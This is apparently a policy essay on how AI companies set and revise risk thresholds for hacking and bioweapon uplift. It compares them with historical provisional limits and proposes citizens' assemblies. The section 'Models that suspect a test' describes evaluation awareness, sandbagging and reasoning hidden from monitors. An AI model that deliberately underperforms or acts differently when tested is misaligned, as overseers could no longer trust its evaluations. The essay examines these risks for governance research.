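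Some changes to thresholds are sensible corrections. Anthropic (2026) explained that it revised its threshold for novel biological weapons in May to more closely match the danger it had in mind. But a company can most easily find fault with a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, just as its Astra model appeared to be reaching the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding stronger monitoring at the same time, so the rewrite was not simply a relaxation. Even so, only OpenAI could decide whether the new rules would be stricter than the old ones.

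A company can also keep its threshold but relax the requirements that apply once a model reaches it. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Anthropic allows a similar argument about rivals, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the company's risk report.

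This argument is partly reasonable, as is Anthropic's case against pausing alone. But Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The fixed baselines do not prevent this, because companies use them only to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. They consider their rivals afterwards, when they decide how to respond. An open-weight model with weak safeguards, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, could give all three companies a reason to relax their precautions at the same time.

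### Outside input and the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. They also promised to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and to explain how they chose them.

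In Seoul, companies also committed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks. A company could keep that promise by reporting that the public takes no part. In practice, companies mostly consult experts. OpenAI works with outside specialists, and Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate". Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only in certain cases, such as when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and the overall level of risk, but they don't decide how much risk society should accept.

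Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as permanent. It acknowledges in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's case for safety.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the US government's threshold for AI hacking skill. Unlike the companies, the director has no product to sell, and the agency probably knows much more than any developer about how many attackers there are and what they can already do. But the benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders can't read the government's threshold as they can the companies'.

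Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because publishing them could show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to score just below the limit. These reasons apply much less to the level of risk the government considers acceptable. Officials could, for example, announce the largest increase in successful attacks on hospitals that they will tolerate, without revealing any test questions.

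### Testing for hacking skill

A threshold's usefulness depends on the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. Tests for hacking can be fairly direct, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. When OpenAI published its Critical threshold in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called it "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it.

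OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. A perfect score shows that a model is very capable, but not how far its ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built complete chains of exploits against both.

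Companies can badly misjudge a model's capabilities. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Testing for biological uplift

Biology is much harder to test, because nobody can ethically check whether a model helps people make a weapon. Written tests measure a model's knowledge, but a person also needs practical skill to use that knowledge in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic material.

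The AI models did not significantly change how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without (6.6%) completed it, far too few to rule out a modest effect. The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

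Comparing that range with the worked example shows how the value judgement affects the evidence a threshold needs. The trial suggests that these models fall below the limit if society accepts a multiplier of 3, but it cannot show whether they fall below a limit of 1.2, because the true figure could easily be higher or lower. Testing against the stricter limit would take a much larger trial. The comparison also treats the trial as stronger evidence than it is, because success at one laboratory task falls far short of a successful attack, and people other than novices might attempt one.

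A careful trial can also take longer than the interval between models, so companies usually have to decide without one. The trial published in February 2026 tested models from mid-2025. By that September, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological threshold, according to the model's system card.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because the threshold describes a well-funded team making a new weapon as dangerous as a pandemic. Anthropic can test parts of that work or ask experts how useful the model's advice is, but it can't observe a team making such a weapon.

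### Models that suspect a test

Testers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks how a model behaves when it has the chance to do something harmful or forbidden. If the model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act in use.

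The finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicions, and it does not directly concern tests of biological or hacking skill. But a model could in principle hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and a capability threshold would then fail without anyone noticing. The institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which removes one way of detecting sandbagging.

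In October 2026 the testing group METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from this source was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason will weaken as models become more capable.

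### What to do when the tests are unclear

Tests often leave doubt, so a company also needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that was not yet under stricter security controls, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

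Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had not found the threshold crossed.

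A company that treats a threshold as crossed whenever it is in doubt will restrict some harmless models, which hurts its customers and the defenders who could have used them. If it waits for proof, it will release some dangerous models, and the harm may fall on people who never used them. Deciding how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid the other is as much a value judgement as choosing the last number in the worked example, and each company now makes that judgement alone.

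## How did earlier technologies manage the wait for a law?

AI companies are setting limits on a new technology before the law does, as other fields have done. Geneticists in the 1970s, British embryologists and nuclear regulators in the 1980s, and American virologists in the 2010s worked under provisional limits. The public had almost no part in setting some of these limits, but at the other extreme, a board of residents made recommendations that became law.

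### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1973, researchers in California joined genes for antibiotic resistance and inserted them into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. No law covered the work, and other biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes.

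In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

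The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a meeting of experts talking to experts. Berg chose the guests, and the 16 journalists who attended had to agree to publish nothing until it was over. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter insisting that such decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the participants never formally discussed it. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five opposed the final statement.

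A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in 1976 and matched each type of experiment with two kinds of protection. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. Biological containment ranged from EK1 to EK3 and relied on weakened bacteria. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

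NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines, but it had no such power over a company that paid for its own experiments.

### The Cambridge review board

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who wanted to ban the research, told the Harvard scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" (abbreviations) because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976)). According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4. The council later extended the moratorium into February 1977.

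The council also asked for a review board. In a letter of August 1976 from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and few who understood the subject had not already taken a side. He therefore appointed residents:

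- the city's health commissioner, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, and a public health nurse;
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, and a scholar of urban policy;
- a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor, and a member of a neighbourhood committee.

None of them did research in biology, but they weren't a cross-section of the city either. Sullivan picked them himself, and a third worked in health.

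The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, and could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. According to Cambridge Day, members met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

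They unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council put these into law on 7 February 1977 by 9 votes to 0, with even Vellucci in favour. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to:

- write a safety manual and train all staff;
- include technicians and at least one outside member of the community on their safety committees;
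- use bacteria weakened to at least EK2 in every P3 experiment;
- test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
- try to check whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

The ordinance banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 with EK2. A new city committee would review every project. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

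The additions were modest, but the ordinance made the federal guidelines binding on everyone in Cambridge, whoever paid for the work. A board of residents had helped to close the gap left by NIH's reliance on funding to enforce the guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, both praised the board's work. Their agreement is some evidence that the process was fair, but presentation may still have influenced the result. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument.

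Cambridge kept changing its rules as the technology spread. In November 1980 the council revived the board to study manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). In 1981 the city switched from reviewing individual projects to issuing permits, and it still has an ordinance. Nationally, the NIH guidelines took the place of a statute. NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978, as researchers found the dangers were smaller than they had feared. By 1991 none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared, which could mean that containment worked or that the research had posed little danger.

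### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report proposed a statutory licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, which is about when the first trace of the body's axis appears. A US government report had suggested the same limit in 1979, but it never became American law, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

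Warnock's committee was divided, but a majority supported research under strict controls. The Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here* lists the Church of England and the main medical and scientific bodies among those who welcomed the report. The Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many politicians opposed it, and some people called for a moratorium.

Parliament took six years to act. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority as an interim measure, according to the archive catalogue AIM25. The authority licensed IVF and embryo research and applied Warnock's limit, but it had no legal power over clinics that ignored it. A minister told Parliament that April that the research council paid for the authority out of its government grant (Hansard, 1985).

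The Spectator (1986) complained that the two professional bodies had rushed into a "legislative vacuum" and that embryo experiments were becoming an accepted part of national life. This is a serious objection to any voluntary scheme, because the people who run it can settle a moral question in practice before the public has decided it. But the two bodies may also have saved the research, since Parliament might well have banned the work if it had legislated immediately. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* reported that earlier votes suggested four in five MPs thought an embryo should have all the rights of a human being.

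The public contributed mostly through consultation and its elected representatives. The government invited comments in December 1986 and received many, expressing a wide range of views. It then gave Parliament two versions of the crucial clause, one allowing embryo research within strict limits and one effectively banning it, and the parties mostly let their members vote freely. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. It allowed research on embryos up to 14 days and ended more than five years of voluntary licensing.

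The 14-day limit on human embryo research lasted for decades because researchers could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach it. Until about 2016, embryos survived in the laboratory for at most five or six days, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Once researchers could keep embryos alive longer, they had a reason to want the limit changed. In 2024 the British regulator recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

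### Sizewell B and the tolerability of risk

Britain already had a nuclear safety law in the 1980s, and inspectors could refuse to license a reactor, but it had no public statement of how much risk they would allow. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station from January 1983 to March 1985, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, publish one. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

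HSE published its answer in February 1988 and revised it in 1992. Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. The revised version uses these figures:

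| Yearly risk of death | What the figure means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should normally face | The riskiest jobs that large groups of people do, such as coal-face mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
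| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a new nuclear power station | The Hinkley Point inquiry |
| 1 in 1 million | Low enough that further spending on safety is not normally required | About the risk of electrocution at home |

Operators must reduce any risk between the upper limit and the acceptable level until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. They can't just stay under the upper limit, because if 10,000 people lived next to a plant and each faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, one of them would die every year on average. HSE estimated that most people living near a nuclear plant faced a risk of about 1 in a million.

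HSE invited comments on the first version but had received only 24 by July 1988 (Hansard, 1988). The Hinkley Point inquiry examined the document closely and had a clearer effect. Its inspector, Michael Barnes, proposed a limit on risk to the public ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE kept its own figure for industry in general but adopted his for new nuclear stations. It rejected his proposed limit on the average risk to workers, because an operator could change the average by changing who counted as a worker.

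HSE found it harder to set a limit for disasters. It compared nuclear accidents with risks the country already lived with, such as a major accident at the chemical and oil plants on Canvey Island, near London, or a freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier. In 1988 it concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it thought it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors would be too many, because nobody knew the risks of future designs. It favoured a limit for each plant instead.

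HSE ended the document by leaving Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. HSE's limits had no end date, and regulators increasingly applied the same approach to other industries.

### The pause on virus experiments

Some virologists make viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of these experiments. According to HHS, the US health department, the pause covered work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air between mammals. During the pause, officials would assess the risks and benefits with scientists and other "stakeholders" and write a new policy. Laypeople had no role comparable to the Cambridge board's.

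The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when HHS issued a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. Other agencies could have set up similar reviews, but none did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office that handles health emergencies, lists only four projects reviewed under the framework. HHS approved two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. Both approved projects had lost funding for their riskier experiments during the pause. Four cases are too few to show whether the reviewers approved the right experiments, and they saw a project only if the funding agency referred it.

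The government replaced the framework with a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 again suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal money for the most dangerous work and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. The suspension continues until agencies have written detailed rules and the new body exists. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported warnings from infectious disease experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

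According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require a statute. Twelve years after the first pause, Congress has not passed one. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. Outside those cases, it allows a scientist to use AI to design a more dangerous virus, though not to build it with federal money. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

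### What carries over to AI

The table compares the measures by who had to comply and what made them do so.

| Measure | Who had to comply | Why they complied | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium | Molecular biologists worldwide | Pressure from colleagues | 7 months | Funding rules, later relaxed |
| Cambridge moratorium | Harvard and MIT | A request from the city council | About 7 months | City ordinance |
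| Voluntary embryo licensing | British clinics and laboratories | Professional standing and the prospect of a law | 5 years 8 months | Act of Parliament |
| Tolerability limits | Operators of nuclear plants | Existing licensing law | No end date | Use in other industries |
| Virus funding pause | Federally funded laboratories | Loss of grants | 3 years 2 months | Review policy, then a second suspension |

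A pause should be easier to arrange in frontier AI than it was in biology, because frontier AI has few developers, whereas Berg had to persuade laboratories in many countries. But most American biologists depended on NIH for money, and the leading AI companies don't depend on government research grants. A pause imposed through research funding would therefore miss nearly all frontier AI development, just as the American pauses missed privately funded virus laboratories. Governments would need another form of control, such as a licence or limits on computing power.

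Berg's moratorium also came before much of a biotechnology industry existed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and the first major company, Genentech, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. AI developers already have customers and investors to lose, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because its competitors would continue. Companies under commercial pressure can still wait a long time if they need permission to proceed, as the company that wanted to build Sizewell B did during 26 months of hearings. A voluntary pause doesn't assure a company that its rivals will wait too.

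AI is changing much faster than any of these technologies did. Warnock's committee set its limit about 32 years before scientists could reach it, whereas Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" hacking threshold in less than 17 months. The Cambridge board took four months to decide. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in five months, so a similar board that began work on the day of a model's release would finish with only about a month of the defenders' head start left. Lay boards are too slow to judge individual models, but they could help set a limit in advance, as Warnock's committee did.

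The biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that AI models are easy to copy. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them, while a reactor has to be built and embryo research needs a laboratory and donated eggs. Bacteria do copy themselves, which is why the NIH guidelines required weakened strains that would die outside the laboratory. Nothing comparable limits the spread of stolen or published weights. The rules for recombinant DNA could also be relaxed safely, one step at a time, because a laboratory could tighten its containment again if something went wrong, whereas an AI developer can't recall weights it has published.

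Containment was meant to prevent accidents, and careful scientists had every reason to cooperate. Restrictions on AI models have to work against people trying to get around them. The Cambridge rules on training and monitoring illnesses would have done little to stop a researcher who wanted to cause an epidemic. They are a closer model for preventing accidents such as the break-ins of summer 2026. An AI company could also include an outside community member on its safety committee, as each laboratory did.

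HSE's method applies to AI better than its numbers do. HSE published its limits, explained the comparison behind each one and changed a figure after a public inquiry, all of which could be done for AI. But its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year protects individuals who live near a plant. If an AI model exposed each of Britain's roughly 70 million people to that much risk, about 7,000 would die every year on average. Even the "acceptable" level of 1 in a million would mean 70 deaths a year. A model that anyone can use needs a limit on total harm, and probably one that covers all models together, since ten models that each just meet a limit can be ten times as dangerous as one. HSE proposed this kind of limit for reactors in 1988 but could no longer specify one in 1992.

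## What could public deliberation decide about AI thresholds?

A limit on the total harm from AI models has to be a number, and evidence alone cannot determine what that number should be. Two virologists may agree that a model would lead to one extra biological attack per century and still disagree about whether to release it, even if neither has made a scientific mistake.

### Why expertise cannot settle acceptable risk

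Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Long before the debate over AI risk, he held that risk analysts would have to interpret public attitudes and values as well as calculate probabilities, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies the same idea to AI. It advises developers to consult the public and regulators when setting their risk tolerance, which it defines as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems.

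Few AI developers have clearly stated how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and none reached 25% on defining risk tolerance. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, a step it says no major jurisdiction has taken. It cites aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as a precedent, but that example seems to count against the need for deliberation, since experts set the limit without consulting a panel of passengers and flying is very safe. The paper argues that many uses of AI have no accident record and no existing agreement about what is safe enough, so deliberation has to create that agreement. Passengers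 also choose to fly, whereas a hospital patient has no say in whether a criminal gets a new hacking tool.

### Tasks for an assembly and tasks for experts

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are very good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these questions benefit from slow discussion. They are bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists and a quick answer. Sharing the details with a large group could also spread dangerous information.

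In an emergency, officials have to choose the response, but Xiyue argues that an assembly can help set limits on their actions in advance. Afterwards, it can review whether they acted legitimately. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 raised all of these tasks, as well as a choice between trade-offs:

| Task | Who could do it | Question in the Fable 5 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| State values and tolerable risk | Assembly | How much extra help for attackers justifies taking a model away from its customers? |
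| Choose between trade-offs | Assembly, using experts' estimates | Is it better to cut off everyone, or to let vetted defenders keep access? |
| Limit emergency powers in advance | Assembly advises, legislature decides | How long may an order last without published reasons? |
| Diagnose the incident | Technical experts | Did Amazon's bypass unlock the model's full hacking ability? |
| Review the officials' conduct | Assembly, using experts' findings | Did the Commerce Department stay within its limits? |

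If Congress had set emergency limits before June, Lutnick could still have acted within hours. But he would have had to say which limit Fable 5 had crossed, and Anthropic could have answered that specific charge.

The review is harder than Xiyue's essay suggests. An assembly can't judge whether Commerce overreacted without knowing what the bypass made possible. It would need independent experts to establish that, and some of their evidence would be secret.

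Weighing trade-offs also depends on expert estimates. Xiyue gives the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as an example of a successful assembly. It started from a long-term emissions target and proposed policies to meet it, while considering who should bear the burden. AI has no such agreed target, so an assembly would have to help choose one.

### From a lottery to a recommendation

Assemblies differ in their details, but one on an AI threshold could work as follows:

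1. **Mandate.** A legislature or regulator writes the question and promises to respond publicly to every recommendation by a fixed date.
2. **Lottery.** Organisers invite several thousand residents at random. From those who accept, a second lottery picks about 100 who match the population in age, sex, region and education. Members receive pay and help with childcare.
3. **Evidence.** Over several weekends, members hear from scientists, developers, security teams and people who would suffer from an attack. Members question these witnesses and can ask for others.
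4. **Discussion.** Members talk in small groups, with facilitators who stop confident speakers from dominating.
5. **Vote.** Members draft recommendations and vote on them, often requiring a large majority. Those who disagree can record their reasons.

The lottery matters because people who choose to attend an event about AI are unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at Harvard, surveyed before the event began, gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. The wording and dates differed, but self-selection probably explains part of the gap. A lottery reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can decline the invitation. Organisers can also choose members so that their attitudes to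 AI match those of the population.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a panel of interested parties as one proposal. Such a panel would be quicker to set up, but companies and campaign groups would send people with positions to defend. The Cambridge city manager rejected a similar mix of members in 1976 for much the same reason.

A group of 100 is large enough to reveal a clear public preference but not a narrow one. If 60% of the population would favour a stricter limit after hearing the evidence, a perfectly random group of 100 would have a majority for it about 97% of the time. If only 52% would favour it, the figure falls to about 62%. Requiring a large majority, or running two assemblies separately and comparing their answers, guards against a majority that arises by chance.

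### A question for an assembly

An assembly could address the problem that OpenAI faced with Astra in August 2026, when the company could not tell whether its model had crossed a threshold:

> Testers are unsure whether a new AI model would let an ordinary criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Officials can limit the model to vetted defenders for three months. How many harmless models would you restrict this way to stop one dangerous model from reaching the public?

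To answer this, members need to understand what happens to patients when a hospital loses its computers, and what researchers, small firms and ordinary customers lose during three months without a model. They can answer without knowing how an exploit works.

A regulator can convert the answer into a threshold:

> Lowest chance of danger that triggers a restriction = 1 ÷ (1 + harmless models restricted for each dangerous one)

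If members would restrict 19 harmless models to stop one dangerous model, officials should restrict any model with at least a 1 in 20 chance of being dangerous.

| Harmless models restricted for each dangerous one | Restrict if the chance of danger is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Members would probably give a range of answers. The regulator could start from the median, publish the full range with members' reasons, and explain any departure from the median. Testers would then estimate the chance that a particular model is dangerous. If they estimated 10%, the regulator would restrict the model under a 5% limit but allow its release under a 20% limit.

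Independent testers, not the developer, would have to make that estimate. The assembly would also need to give a separate answer for biological weapons, because a mistaken release could do far more harm and three months might not be enough time to prepare. To set the limit on successful attacks in the earlier worked example, members would choose how many extra successes to accept, and specialists would supply the other figures.

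### What polls can and cannot tell

Putting such questions in an opinion poll would be cheaper, and polls already show that many people are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

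The size of the majority depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls whose figures ranged from 55% to 77%. The lowest and highest both come from September 2026. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 55% said slow down or stop. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should slow down or stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one or the other. That condition makes a pause sound temporary and reasonable, which probably explains much of the difference.

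The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Australians surveyed for the foundation Minderoo (2026) most often preferred a balance between safety and innovation. When the pollsters offered only strict or minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones.

Surveys that ask about pausing or accepting catastrophe come closer to a threshold. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until someone proved it safe. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians with more specific questions:

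- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would reject even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers suggest that many people would choose a much stricter limit than the industry's. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing caution, and few people have practice comparing 1% with 0.1%. Someone who supports a 10-year delay in a survey might change their mind after hearing from a patient waiting for a drug, or might become more convinced after hearing from a biosecurity expert.

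Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge a proposal. Deliberation produces a judgement with reasons, from people who have heard the drawbacks on each side. A deliberative poll combines the two methods by surveying a random sample before and after its members discuss the evidence, which shows how much their initial views changed.

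### What companies and governments have tried

No public deliberation has set a threshold for a dangerous AI capability. Most of the experiments so far have been about how chatbots should behave or how public bodies should use AI.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes the main company projects. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* cover the two American public processes of 2026.

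| Process | Participants | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small online discussion groups | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Online contributions to a set of principles | How a chatbot should behave |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Community forums | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
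| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Interviews by an AI model | How people use AI and what they hope for |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who wished to join | State consultation | Priorities for AI policy |
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | 40 residents chosen by lot | Assembly over three weekends | The county's own use of AI |

The experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, had the clearest technical result. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. The experiment's effect on the company's later decisions is harder to see. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model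 itself.

For a 2023 programme, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of gathering public input. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these methods, which drew on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that finds points of agreement in large online discussions. OpenAI said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions" (quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*). Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

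The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence came nearer to addressing thresholds. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, calls it the first national public assembly on AI governance. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, expert witnesses were to write short memos and answer questions, and organisers were to survey members' knowledge of AI before and after. Members would recommend a risk framework for the US government. But the topics included biometrics and health care, and organisers planned to influence policy through a public report, which officials were free to ignore.

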